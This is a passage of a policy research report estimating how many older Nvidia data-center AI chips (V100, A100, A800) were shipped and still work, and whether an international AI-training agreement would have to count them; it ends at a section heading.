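# Older data-center AI chips as a hidden reserve of computing power under an international AI agreement

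## What legacy accelerators are and how their computing power is measured

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic used to train and run neural networks. The largest seller is the American company Nvidia, which calls its accelerators GPUs. It launched the V100 in 2017, the A100 in 2020 and the H100 in 2022, and began shipping its Blackwell generation in late 2024. Legacy accelerators are data-center chips from generations before the H100. They include the A800, a variant of the A100 that Nvidia sold in China until the United States banned its export in October 2023.

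These older chips matter to proposals for an international agreement that would limit AI training, because inspectors cannot enforce a limit without knowing where the chips are. In the scheme that Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors would first locate every AI chip as of some starting date, through declarations and site visits or by monitoring the factories, and would then keep track of the chips. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for secret data centers because, they argue, covert sites may be hard to detect, training can be spread over many locations so that any single site matters less, and the supply chain for new chips is narrow enough to watch. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), gives its parties 120 days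 to locate, inventory and consolidate their "covered chip clusters", meaning sets of AI chips above a stated size.

This scheme works poorly for old chips. A V100 sold in 2018 has already left the supply chain, so monitoring at the factory will not detect it, and public records of where such chips went are sparse. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*, a database from a research group that collects statistics on AI, listed over 500 large installations before the group deprecated it. According to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), the database covered 10–20% of the world's GPU cluster performance in early 2025. It covered about 12% of A100s and about 2% of the chips that Nvidia designed for China, such as the A800. It also excluded small sites, since for most of the period a cluster needed at least 1% of the performance of the largest known cluster at the time to qualify. Many old chips may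 be at such sites. The University of Tübingen's *V100* (2026), a page in the user guide to a university computing cluster, dates from July 2026, nine years after the chip's launch.

This section asks how much computing power the surviving legacy accelerators could still supply, and whether an agreement would have to count them. We first need to define some terms and choose a unit of measurement, because the answer changes with the unit.

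### Runs, operations and chips

A training run sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, through a long series of small adjustments. The draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, defines the term broadly to include initial training on large datasets, later fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own output.

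FLOP, short for floating-point operations, counts the additions and multiplications in a run and so measures its size. FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip performs them, and one TFLOP/s is a trillion per second. Manufacturers publish peak rates. In its technical notes on the A100, Nvidia bases them on the chip's boost clock, a high operating frequency that the chip may not hold under heavy load. Chips also spend part of every run waiting for data. Utilization is the fraction of the rated speed that a run turns into useful work, and it links the speed of the hardware to the size of the run:

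training FLOP = number of chips × rated FLOP/s × utilization × seconds

At an assumed utilization of 40%, 1,000 A100s rated at 312 TFLOP/s each would complete roughly 10^24 FLOP in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). The same number of V100s, at 125 TFLOP/s each, would complete about 4 × 10^23. The 40% is a round figure for the example, and utilization may be higher or lower on an old chip than on a new one.

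A number format is the way a chip stores numbers. Using fewer bits per number makes arithmetic faster but less precise. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 covers a wider range of magnitudes with fewer significant digits. FP8 uses 8 bits and FP4 uses 4. A chip gains speed from a shorter format only if it has circuits for that format, and the supported formats vary by generation. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Unveils Its Next-Generation 7nm Ampere A100 GPU for Data Centers* lists FP16 but not BF16 or 8-bit integers (INT8) for the V100's tensor cores, the units that do the matrix arithmetic. The A100 supports all three. The H100 introduced FP8, and Blackwell introduced FP4. Experiments are needed to determine whether a missing format also makes training harder, beyond the loss of speed.

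Memory capacity is the amount of data that a chip can hold close to its arithmetic units. A model with 70 billion parameters in a 16-bit format takes up 140 GB for the parameters alone, so it needs at least two 80 GB A100s or five 32 GB V100s. Training needs several times more memory to hold intermediate results. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which data moves between memory and the arithmetic units, which sit idle when bandwidth is too low.

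Interconnect means the links that carry data between chips. Nvidia's chips use a fast link called NVLink within a server and a slower network between servers. The gap is wide even in newer equipment. Nvidia's specifications for its eight-chip HGX H100 board list 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth for each chip, but 800 GB/s of network bandwidth for the whole board, or 100 GB/s per chip. The work of a large run therefore has to be divided so that most of the traffic stays on the fast links.

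### Specifications by generation

The table gives figures for SXM modules, the versions that Nvidia makes for tightly linked servers.

| Chip | Launch | 16-bit rate (TFLOP/s) | 8-bit rate (trillion operations/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | NVLink (GB/s) | Maximum power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | no faster mode | 16 or 32 | 900 | 300 | 300 |
| A100 40 GB | 2020 | 312 | 624 | 40 | 1,555 | 600 | 400 |
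| A100 80 GB | 2020 | 312 | 624 | 80 | 2,039 | 600 | 400 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 1,979 | 80 | 3,350 | 900 | 700 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2024 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 180 | 7,700 | 1,800 | 1,000 |

The V100 figures come from Nvidia's datasheet (2019), the A100 figures from Nvidia (2021), the H100 figures from Nvidia's product page, and the B200 figures from Nvidia's Blackwell datasheet (2026). The H100 and B200 launch years come from Epoch AI's record of first shipments.

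Nvidia's pages list higher figures for the newer chips than the table does. The H100's listed 1,979 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, for example, assumes sparsity, a feature that doubles the rate when a model's parameters contain zeros in a regular pattern. The V100 lacks this feature, so the table uses ordinary ("dense") rates throughout, which are half the listed ones for the H100 and B200. Comparing the V100's 125 TFLOP/s with the H100's 1,979 would understate the V100's relative performance by a factor of two.

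Versions of the same chip differ as well. A V100 on a standard PCIe card runs at 112 TFLOP/s, nearly as fast as the SXM module, but its 32 GB/s interconnect is only about a tenth as fast. A simple count of surviving V100s is therefore a poor guide to how many could work together on one large job. Among newer chips, the Blackwell chips in Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks run about a tenth faster than the B200 in the table and draw up to 1,200 W each.

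Chips' arithmetic speed has grown faster than their memory bandwidth and link speed. A V100 has about an eighth of the H100's 16-bit rate, but more than a quarter of its memory bandwidth and a third of its link speed. The 80 GB A100 has roughly a third of the H100's 16-bit rate, three-fifths of its memory bandwidth and two-thirds of its link speed. Comparing chips by FLOP/s therefore understates how well older ones perform on work limited mainly by memory bandwidth, such as generating text for one user at a time.

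### The H100-equivalent

The usual unit for adding up a mixed stock of chips is the H100-equivalent, which is the computing rate of one H100. By 16-bit rate, an A100 equals 312/989, or about 0.32, of an H100, a V100 about 0.126, and a B200 about 2.3. On this scale, 100,000 V100s equal about 12,600 H100s.

The draft treaty at If Anyone Builds It defines the unit as 990 TFLOP/s in FP16, or as a "total processing performance" (TPP) of 15,840. TPP is the rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. The V100's TPP is 125 × 16 = 2,000. The A100's is 4,992 in both 16-bit and 8-bit formats, since 312 × 16 = 624 × 8. Multiplying by the bit length cancels the extra speed of shorter formats, so for these chips TPP gives the same ratios as the 16-bit rate.

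American export law already measures chips this way. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) controls any data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and controls weaker chips only if they also have enough performance per square millimeter of silicon (performance density). The A100 is just above the 4,800 threshold. The V100 has a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 815 mm², which gives it a density of about 2.5. It appears to fall outside every category, because the lower tier begins at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. A companion provision, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025), set an annual allowance of 26.9 million TPP for each recipient of controlled chips, equivalent to about 1,700 H100s or 5,400 A100s.

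A threshold of this kind can exclude a whole generation of chips from a count. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a widely read scenario of AI development, counts only chips with a TPP of at least 4,000 and a density of at least 4. That cut-off is just below the A100 and excludes every V100. This is a reasonable simplification for a forecast of frontier training, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether old chips are negligible, because it assumes that V100s are.

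Epoch AI, whose estimates of chip sales are a main source on the world's stock, appears to use yet another scale. In explaining its figures for the Chinese company Huawei, Epoch says that its dataset uses each chip's maximum rate in formats of eight bits or more. Its figure for another Chinese chip, Cambricon's Siyuan 590, fits that rule. Epoch divides the chip's 8-bit rate of 512 trillion operations per second by the H100's 1,979 and gets 0.26 H100-equivalents. Comparing the two chips' 16-bit rates instead would give 0.35, based on a reported 345 TFLOP/s for the Siyuan 590.

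The two methods agree for the A100 because its speed doubles at eight bits, like the H100's. The V100 has no faster 8-bit mode, so Epoch's rule would compare its 125 trillion operations per second with the H100's 1,979 trillion and value it at 0.06 of an H100 instead of 0.13. Epoch's sales estimates do not list V100s, so the 0.06 is inferred from the rule. The rule also halves the value of Google's TPU v4 and AMD's MI250X, which have no faster 8-bit mode either. A chip's 8-bit rate can also differ between integer and floating-point formats. Nvidia's later Blackwell chip, the B300, matches the B200 in FP8 but performs under 200 trillion INT8 operations per second, so by INT8 alone it would rank below an A100.

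The right value for the V100 depends on the number format the H100s in the comparison would use for training. If they would use 16-bit arithmetic, one V100 replaces 0.13 of an H100. If they would use FP8, it replaces closer to 0.06, depending on how much of the run stays in longer formats. The draft treaty text uses both approaches. It rates hardware by 16-bit speed or TPP, but it counts the FLOP of a training run either as FP16-equivalent operations or as total operations in the format used, whichever is higher. An H100 working in FP8 can therefore use up a FLOP allowance twice as fast as one working in FP16, though the treaty rates the two chips the same. The 16-bit unit is the more cautious choice for judging whether an agreement can safely ignore old chips, because it gives them the larger value.

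How much legacy chips matter depends on how many survive, how much useful work each can do, and where the agreement sets its limit on computing. The number of survivors, or installed base, is sales minus failures, retirements and destruction. Useful work per chip is rated speed times utilization times running time, and it depends on memory, interconnect and number formats as well as the chip's age. Multiplying the number of survivors by the work per chip gives the FLOP that the old fleet could deliver, so a factor-of-two error in either figure produces a factor-of-two error in the result. The agreement's limit could make a much larger difference. A fleet that would add only a small fraction to a frontier run, one at or near the largest scale of its time, might be more than enough for a run just above a low treaty cap.

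## Sales records: how many V100s and A100s were shipped

Nvidia does not publish how many V100s or A100s it sold, so analysts estimate the numbers from its revenue. The most detailed estimate is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments by chip model and quarter. Its Nvidia figures begin in early 2022, when the V100 was almost five years old and Nvidia had been shipping A100s for nineteen months. The database therefore leaves out every V100 and the A100s shipped in 2020 and 2021. Analysts can make a rougher estimate of these missing chips from Nvidia's revenue for the years before 2022.

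### Epoch AI's count for 2022 and 2023

Nvidia reports its data-center revenue every quarter and divides it into compute, which is mostly chips and servers, and networking. In fiscal 2023, which ran from February 2022 to January 2023, data-center revenue was $15.0 billion and compute revenue was $11.3 billion. The next year's figures were $47.5 billion and $38.9 billion. Epoch AI treats 95–99% of compute revenue as hardware sales and the rest as software and cloud services. For each model it then calculates:

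chips shipped = hardware revenue × the model's share of that revenue ÷ price per chip

The shares come mainly from Nvidia's comments to investors. The A100 dominated sales until late 2022. By January 2023 Nvidia said H100 revenue was much higher than A100 revenue, and by September 2023 it called A100 sales the "tail end" of that generation.

Prices are harder to establish, and Epoch assumes $10,000 to $15,000 per A100. The lower figure matches 2023 press and analyst reports of about $10,000 for a single A100 or A800. The upper figure allows for chips sold inside complete servers, because Nvidia's compute revenue also includes the servers' other parts. Nvidia's eight-chip A100 server had a list price of $199,000 in 2020, or about $25,000 per chip before bulk discounts.

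Epoch AI publishes a median estimate for each quarter, with 5th and 95th percentiles. The medians in its January 2026 table add up as follows.

| Year | A100 | A800 | Both, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (from January 31) | 702,000 | 28,000 | 230,000 |
| 2023 | 193,000 | 93,000 | 90,000 |
| Total | 896,000 | 121,000 | 321,000 |

About 1.02 million chips therefore shipped in the two years, 72% of them in 2022. Adding the quarterly 5th percentiles gives 0.78 million chips and adding the 95th percentiles gives 1.32 million, but these totals form a 90% range only if every quarter's estimate is wrong in the same direction by a similar amount. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the range would be roughly 0.93–1.13 million. The wider range is closer to correct here because much of the uncertainty comes from a price assumption that applies to all the quarters.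 Moving the A100's price from the middle of Epoch's range to either end changes the count by about 20%, compared with published quarterly ranges that run from about 23% below the median to 30% above it.

These chips are a small part of the world's AI computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a 2026 article in a newsletter on Chinese technology, cites an Epoch estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents for cumulative sales by the leading chip designers. The A100s and A800s of 2022 and 2023 come to 1.6% of that. (Epoch's overview *What you need to know about AI chips* also gives a figure of 20 million, for late 2025, but it counts individual chips of all kinds.)

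The share has since fallen because the total keeps growing. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity added each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. Its *AI chips* page (sales data last updated November 24, 2026) reports that shipments of Google's TPU chips reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, six times the two-year total for the A100 and A800.

The A100 figures are harder to check than those for newer chips, because Nvidia has not said how many A100s it shipped. For the newer chips, Epoch AI could compare its model with a statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and 3 million Blackwell chips, excluding China. Epoch's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is about 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell.

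Even careful estimates can have larger errors when a company has disclosed nothing. Epoch first estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million of its Trainium2 chips, but Amazon later gave a figure of 1.4 million. Epoch's estimate was weaker than the A100 estimate because it relied on data-center evidence rather than reported revenue.

### Reconstructing sales from 2017 to 2021

According to its annual reports, Nvidia's data-center revenue was $1.93 billion in fiscal 2018, $2.93 billion in fiscal 2019, $2.98 billion in fiscal 2020, $6.70 billion in fiscal 2021 and $10.61 billion in fiscal 2022. Those five years run from the end of January 2017 to January 30, 2022, the day before Epoch's series begins.

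Estimating the number of chips from this revenue requires three kinds of assumption. The first is the share of revenue that came from networking. Nvidia had little networking business until it completed its purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, in April 2020, so the calculation below deducts nothing for networking before fiscal 2021. From fiscal 2021 on, the middle case deducts 25%, which was networking's share in fiscal 2023.

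The product mix is also uncertain. Nvidia sold the older P100 and cheaper cards such as the T4 as well, and it did not say how much each brought in, so the shares in the table are judgments with wide ranges. They are based on the assumption that V100 sales were negligible after fiscal 2021.

The last is price. The Next Platform, a trade publication on data-center hardware, puts both the V100 and the A100 at around $10,000 at launch. The V100 cases range from 20% below that figure to 20% above it, and the A100 cases use Epoch's range.

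| Assumption or result | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networking share of revenue, fiscal 2021–2022 | 30% | 25% | 20% |
| V100 share of the remainder, fiscal 2018–2020 | 45% | 60% | 75% |
| V100 share, fiscal 2021 | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| A100 share, fiscal 2021 | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| A100 share, fiscal 2022 | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| V100 price | $12,000 | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| A100 price | $15,000 | $12,000 | $10,000 |
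| **V100s shipped** | 370,000 | 620,000 | 1,000,000 |
| **A100s shipped by January 2022** | 390,000 | 660,000 | 1,030,000 |
| **Both, in H100-equivalents (16-bit)** | 170,000 | 290,000 | 450,000 |

In the middle case, the V100's 60% share of the $7.85 billion from fiscal 2018 to 2020 is $4.7 billion. In fiscal 2021, removing networking leaves $5.0 billion, and the V100's 30% share of that is $1.5 billion. At $10,000 per chip, the $6.2 billion total corresponds to about 620,000 V100s.

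The low case combines several assumptions that all reduce the estimates, and the high case does the reverse, so the true figures probably lie well inside that range. Price and product mix affect the estimates most. Moving between the low and high networking shares changes the A100 count by only about 14%.

The middle case has almost as many V100s as A100s, but the V100s provide only 78,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, compared with 210,000 for the A100s. On Epoch's 8-bit scale, the V100s would provide about 39,000.

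### An earlier estimate by generation

In an earlier breakdown, from February 2025, Epoch AI used a different method to estimate the computing power of all Nvidia data-center chips in service from 2017 to 2024, by generation. It counted the chips of each type that entered operation each month in a dataset of known AI clusters. It then multiplied those counts by estimated prices, assuming each chip's price fell 30% a year after launch, and compared the result with Nvidia's data-center revenue.

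The known clusters accounted for only about 20% of the spending. Epoch scaled them up to cover the rest, assuming the unknown clusters held the same mix of chips. Finally, it converted the chips to 16-bit FLOP/s and subtracted those it expected to have failed.

The V100's generation, Volta, peaks at 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP/s in this breakdown. At 125 TFLOP/s per chip, that is about 880,000 V100s. The A100's generation, Ampere, reaches 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s at the end of 2021, or about 705,000 A100s. The A100 figure is within 7% of the middle case above, but both calculations start from the same revenue, so the match is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

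Epoch's V100 figure is about 40% higher than the middle case because it adds more chips after 2019. Its breakdown implies about 416,000 V100s at the end of 2019, compared with 470,000 in the middle case for January 2020. It then adds about 460,000 by early 2021, while the middle case adds 150,000.

Falling prices explain much of this. A chip that loses 30% of its price each year costs about a third of its launch price after three years, so the same revenue represents about three times as many chips. The A100's price history does not support such a steep fall. The Next Platform put its launch price at about $10,000, and Epoch's later research found about the same price in 2023.

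The cluster dataset also covers mostly large installations, so it includes few small inference cards, which run trained models and do little training. Scaling up the dataset's mix of chips therefore attributes revenue from these cards to the V100 and A100.

Epoch's two estimates can be checked against each other for the years they both cover. In the older breakdown, Ampere capacity grows by 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s between the end of 2021 and the end of 2023, equivalent to about 2.1 million A100s. The newer sales series includes 1.02 million A100s and A800s for almost the same period.

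The older breakdown also undercounts newer chips. It implies that about 465,000 Hopper chips were in service at the end of 2023. The newer series shows about 600,000 shipped by the end of September, and these would have been in service by the end of the year under Epoch's assumed three-month installation delay. The older method apparently counted some Hopper revenue as Ampere revenue. Its figure of 880,000 V100s is therefore better read as a high estimate than as a correction to the middle case.

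### Why TechInsights counted three times as many chips

TechInsights, a semiconductor analysis firm, has much higher figures for 2023 than Epoch. Zuhair, *NVIDIA’s Data Center GPUs Shipments Reached Almost 4 Million in 2023*, cites the firm for 3.76 million Nvidia data-center GPUs shipped that year, with revenue of $36.2 billion. CRN's *Google Was The Third Biggest Data Center Processor Supplier Last Year* gives a TechInsights figure of 3.8 million. Epoch's medians for 2023 total 1.29 million: 889,000 H100s, 116,000 H800s (the H100 variant for China), 193,000 A100s and 93,000 A800s.

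TechInsights' count of 3.76 million must include chips other than these flagship models. At Epoch's prices, the 2023 flagships cost about $26,500 each on average, so 3.76 million of them would have brought in about $100 billion. TechInsights' own revenue figure works out to only $9,600 per unit.

Smaller cards probably explain the difference. Epoch rounds their sales down to zero because it has little information about them. The Next Platform, working from a model by the Wells Fargo analyst Aaron Rakers, concluded that cards such as the T4, A40 and L4 make up most of Nvidia's data-center units, while chips with high-bandwidth memory, such as the V100, A100 and H100, bring in most of the revenue. It estimated that chips with high-bandwidth memory made up about a quarter of units in 2022 and would make up about a third by 2027, and called this a "wild guess". Epoch's 1.29 million would be 34%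 of the TechInsights count.

A simple calculation shows whether the revenue is consistent too. Suppose TechInsights' unit and revenue totals are right, and every unit was either a flagship at Epoch's average price or a smaller card at some lower price. For any given lower price, only one mix of the two produces both totals. The Next Platform expected prices for smaller cards to start at $1,500, with further steps at $2,500 and above, so the table uses $1,500 and $2,500 as average prices for those cards.

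The same test is possible for 2022, when the A100 was the main flagship. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia GPU shipments totaled 3.76m in 2023* reports that the TechInsights count rose 42% from 2022 to 2023, which implies about 2.65 million units in 2022. The 2022 column uses Nvidia's compute revenue of $11.3 billion for fiscal 2023, which covers nearly the same months as calendar 2022.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
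|---|---|---|
| TechInsights units | 2.65 million | 3.76 million |
| Revenue | $11.3 billion | $36.2 billion |
| Average flagship price, from Epoch's estimates | $13,100 | $26,500 |
| Flagships in Epoch's series | 0.77 million | 1.29 million |
| Flagships if smaller cards averaged $1,500 | 0.63 million | 1.22 million |
| Flagships if smaller cards averaged $2,500 | 0.44 million | 1.12 million |

The two counts for 2023 are compatible. About 2.5 million inexpensive cards would explain the difference in units, but they would make up little of the revenue and lower Epoch's flagship count by only 5–14%.

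The effect on 2022 is larger, because flagships were cheaper then and smaller cards made up more of the revenue. If TechInsights' count is right, Epoch's flagship total for 2022, nearly all of it A100s, would have to come down by 18–43%. A lower A100 price would offset this. At $10,000 per A100 and $1,500 per smaller card, the calculation gives 0.77 million flagships, the same as Epoch's figure. If anything, the TechInsights count suggests that Epoch's estimate for 2022 is too high, and it is not evidence that many A100s went uncounted.

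The smaller cards from before the H100, such as the T4 and A40, are also legacy accelerators and may matter, but neither Epoch's series nor the reconstruction includes them. Nvidia rates the T4 at 65 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, about half the V100's rate. The $1,500 case implies roughly 2 million smaller cards for 2022. If they all ran at the T4's rate, they would equal about 130,000 H100-equivalents by rated speed, more than the middle estimate for all V100s. They would be much harder to combine for training, since the T4 has only 16 GB of memory and no NVLink.

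### Total shipments

Combining the reconstruction with Epoch's series gives an estimate of all the V100s, A100s and A800s that Nvidia shipped. The low and high columns use the sums of Epoch's 5th and 95th percentiles, so the range between them is deliberately wide.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100s | 0.37 million | 0.62 million | 1.0 million |
| A100s and A800s | 1.2 million | 1.7 million | 2.4 million |
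| H100-equivalents (16-bit) | 420,000 | 610,000 | 870,000 |

The A100 and A800 account for almost 90% of the computing power in the middle case. A reliable average price for the A100 would therefore narrow the estimate more than better V100 records would. Even if there were 1 million V100s, the middle total would rise by only about 48,000 H100-equivalents, or 8%.

The versions of a chip that customers bought cannot be determined from revenue. Epoch AI has one entry for the A100, covering the 40 GB and 80 GB models and both SXM modules and PCIe cards, and the reconstruction does not separate the V100's versions either. An unknown share of the total is therefore PCIe cards, which are harder to link into large clusters. The totals also include chips that have since been retired. Epoch AI does not subtract these because it considers their effect on the fast-growing world total small, but Nvidia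 has stopped adding to the stock of V100s and A100s, so new sales no longer offset retirements.

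## Failure, retirement and resale records: how many are still in service

An accelerator leaves service when it breaks, is retired or is destroyed. A retired chip may still work, and its owner can store it or sell it, so only destruction or breakage beyond repair removes a chip from a possible reserve. The two numbers to find are therefore how many of the roughly 620,000 V100s and 1.7 million A100s and A800s in the middle shipment estimate still work, and how many of those are running.

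### Errors and dead chips

Accelerators produce errors far more often than they need replacing. The clearest A100 data come from Delta, a computing cluster at the University of Illinois. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the logs of its 448 A100s over 895 days, from October 2022 to March 2025. It counts only errors serious enough to interrupt users' jobs and merges identical messages that arrived within five seconds of each other. The total was 14,821 errors, or one every 1.4 hours across the cluster. Over the same period, Delta's staff replaced four A100s, all because they no longer started up.

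About 60% of the errors came from the unit that manages access to memory, and faulty user programs can trigger these errors. Another 3,857 came from a helper processor on the chip. Clearing one of these requires a reset or a reboot, which in one case kept a server out of use for 23 hours. Only 34 were memory errors that the chip could not correct. After such an error, an A100 switches to a spare row of memory at the next reset, and this worked all 34 times. The A100 servers were still available about 99.4% of the time.

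Four replacements in about 1,100 chip-years is an annual rate of 0.36%. With so few events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 0.9%. The chips were busy only 51% of the time on average, and the record covers two and a half years, so it is weak evidence of how A100s fail at five or six years old. The record for Delta's 608 H100s is even weaker evidence, with two replacements in 146 days, or about 0.8% a year.

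A much higher figure, about 9% a year, comes from Meta's account of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) explains the calculation. Meta recorded 419 unplanned stoppages in 54 days and attributed 148 to faulty GPUs and 72 to their memory. Those 220 events correspond to about nine per hundred chips per year. However, Meta was counting interruptions to a job, and a chip that fails but returns to service after a restart still adds to that count.

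Zeoli also reports on 27,756 V100s that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran at over 80% utilization for five and a half years. Only 0.4% of them had a double-bit error, a memory fault that the chip can detect but not correct. This is not a full failure rate, because it leaves out other kinds of breakdown, but it suggests that years of heavy use did not wear out the memory.

### The failures on Titan

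The best evidence on aging comes from Oak Ridge's Titan supercomputer, which had 18,688 of Nvidia's K20X GPUs and ran for nearly seven years. For the first two years or so, its GPUs failed less often than the laboratory had expected. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that failures began to rise in the second half of 2015. At the peak, three and a half years into its service, Titan was losing an average of 12 servers a day, each with one GPU.

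The cause was a manufacturing defect on the card that carried the GPU, and heat made it worse. The GPU chips were sound, but the laboratory could not easily repair the cards. By July 2017 it had replaced about 9,500 of them, choosing those that Nvidia's model identified as most likely to fail. Many of the cards it removed had not yet failed, so the number of replacements is higher than the number of failures.

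Min, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, counted two types of failure among 19,319 GPUs installed before 2016. Double-bit errors accounted for 3,093 failures, and another 1,127 GPUs lost their connection to the host computer, together 22% of the total. The other 15,099 had not failed in either way when they were removed from the machine or the study ended.

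*GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) covers more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation. Dividing the 4,220 failures by 100,000 gives an annual failure rate of about 4%. The rate for the original cards was probably a little higher, because the total includes time on newer replacements, few of which failed.

Cooling made a large difference. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke reads from the survival curves that more than 95% of the GPUs at the bottom of Titan's cabinets, where the cold air entered, lasted three years. At six years, survival in that group was above 90% in the coolest positions and above 60% in the warmest. Six-year survival rates of 90% and 60% are equivalent to losing less than 2% and about 8% a year, respectively.

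Titan's defect makes it a poor model for the average V100 or A100, but it shows that a flaw shared by a whole product line can stay hidden for years. Delta's record is too short to rule out that risk. Titan also shows that an aging fleet can become hard to use for large jobs while most of its chips still work. Zimmer and colleagues calculated that a job on 4,000 of Titan's original GPUs would run for an average of 11 hours before a failure, compared with 57 hours on 4,000 replacements.

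### Do accelerators last only three years?

The Tom's Hardware article *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* reported a much shorter lifespan of one to three years, citing an unnamed Google architect. Goedecke traced the claim to a social media post by an anonymous investor, who was probably quoting from a service that pays industry insiders for interviews. The architect gave an opinion about chips under constant heavy use, without failure data.

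Epoch AI estimates that A100 shipments ended in 2023, so practically every A100 will be at least three years old by the end of 2026. If chips stayed in service for only three years, cloud companies would have almost no A100s left to rent out by then.

Cloud companies still have many older AI chips in service. Fintool's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026) reports that Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, said in February 2026 that the business had never retired an A100 server and that all of them were sold out. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, has a contract for A100 capacity that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Google has said that some of its TPUs were still running at full utilization after eight years.

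All three companies sell computing time and benefit if customers and investors believe that chips last, as does Nvidia. According to the Korean news article *‘2~3년이면 끝’이라던 GPU…6년 된 엔비디아 A100, 2029년까지 돈 번다* (박, 2026), Nvidia is working with six large financial firms to raise more than $500 billion in outside money for AI infrastructure, and its chief executive has promoted GPUs as long-lived assets that owners can rent out and borrow against. A lender will lend more against a chip that earns money for eight years than against one that earns for three.

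CoreWeave's contract is stronger evidence than an executive's remark, because a customer has agreed to pay. But it doesn't show how many of the company's A100s have failed. Garman's statement doesn't show how many have failed at Amazon either, since Amazon could have kept every server while replacing failed chips inside them. Goedecke suggests Amazon may have had a stock of unused A100s for this purpose.

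### Depreciation and retirement

Accounting records are a common but weak source on lifespans. Depreciation spreads the cost of AI servers over their useful life (Sean, 2026, *GPU Depreciation Explained*), which cloud companies mostly set at five or six years. From January 2025, Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. According to *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), CoreWeave's lenders agreed to a six-year depreciation period with no resale value at the end.

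The investor Michael Burry argues that these periods are too long. According to 박, he puts the economic life of AI servers at two to three years and estimates that large technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. His argument is about how soon better chips make old ones unprofitable. Even if he is right, a chip that is unprofitable in a commercial data center may still work, and it would belong to the reserve.

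Epoch AI's explanation for starting its sales series in 2022 assumes that Nvidia's chips typically last three to six years. If V100s lasted six years, nearly all of them would be out of service by the end of 2026. The assumption has little effect on Epoch's world total, but it would determine the estimate for a fleet made up entirely of old chips.

Scarce electricity gives owners a reason to retire working chips. Goedecke cites a claim that Nvidia's B100, a Blackwell chip, draws twice the power of an A100 but does five times the work, so an owner with a fixed power supply could get more computing by switching. But Tom's Hardware lists power constraints and older infrastructure among the reasons A100s remain profitable. A building designed for 400 W chips may be unable to power or cool racks of much hotter ones, and an owner waiting for a new site can keep earning from the old one.

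The V100 is further into retirement. Zeoli reports that Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, stopped renting out V100s in September 2025. A month earlier, Nvidia had dropped support for the V100's generation in version 13.0 of CUDA, its chip software platform, although earlier versions still run on the V100. Google's cloud service shut down its last P100s, the generation before the V100, in September 2026. According to Zeoli, none of these chips were retired because they had stopped working.

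Research papers show the same difference between the two generations. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts papers that mention each chip and projects the 2026 total from counts up to June 1. Mentions of the V100 fell 34% from 2025 to 2026, while mentions of the A100 were almost unchanged at 15,327. Papers appear months after the work they describe and rarely cover commercial use, so the drop does not measure how many V100s went out of service. The counts are consistent with researchers abandoning the V100 while continuing to use the A100.

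### Rental, resale and where old chips go

Rental demand for the A100 remains broad enough that suppliers market it alongside newer chips. Spheron, which rents out both the A100 and the H100, advises customers in its guide *NVIDIA A100 vs H100* to choose by model size, required speed and whether their software can use FP8. An A100 can therefore still suit a customer with a smaller model or software that works in 16 bits. SK Securities judged in August 2026 that prices for old GPUs were holding at a meaningful level, according to 박.

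High rental demand keeps A100s where they are. Cape Fear Advisors notes that companies rarely dismantle or move a rack after installing it. The loan agreements of CoreWeave and two similar companies, IREN and Nscale, also bar them from selling GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. Few A100s from such companies are therefore likely to reach the second-hand market while the loans last.

There is less evidence on resale, and it is mostly anecdotal. One reader commented under the Tom's Hardware article on short lifespans that used P100s sell for very little on eBay. If V100 prices fall as far, owners will lose little by scrapping them, and any they sell will be cheap enough for hobbyists, small companies and university groups. Chips sold to these buyers are harder to trace than those in a cloud company's fleet.

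### How many still work at the end of 2026

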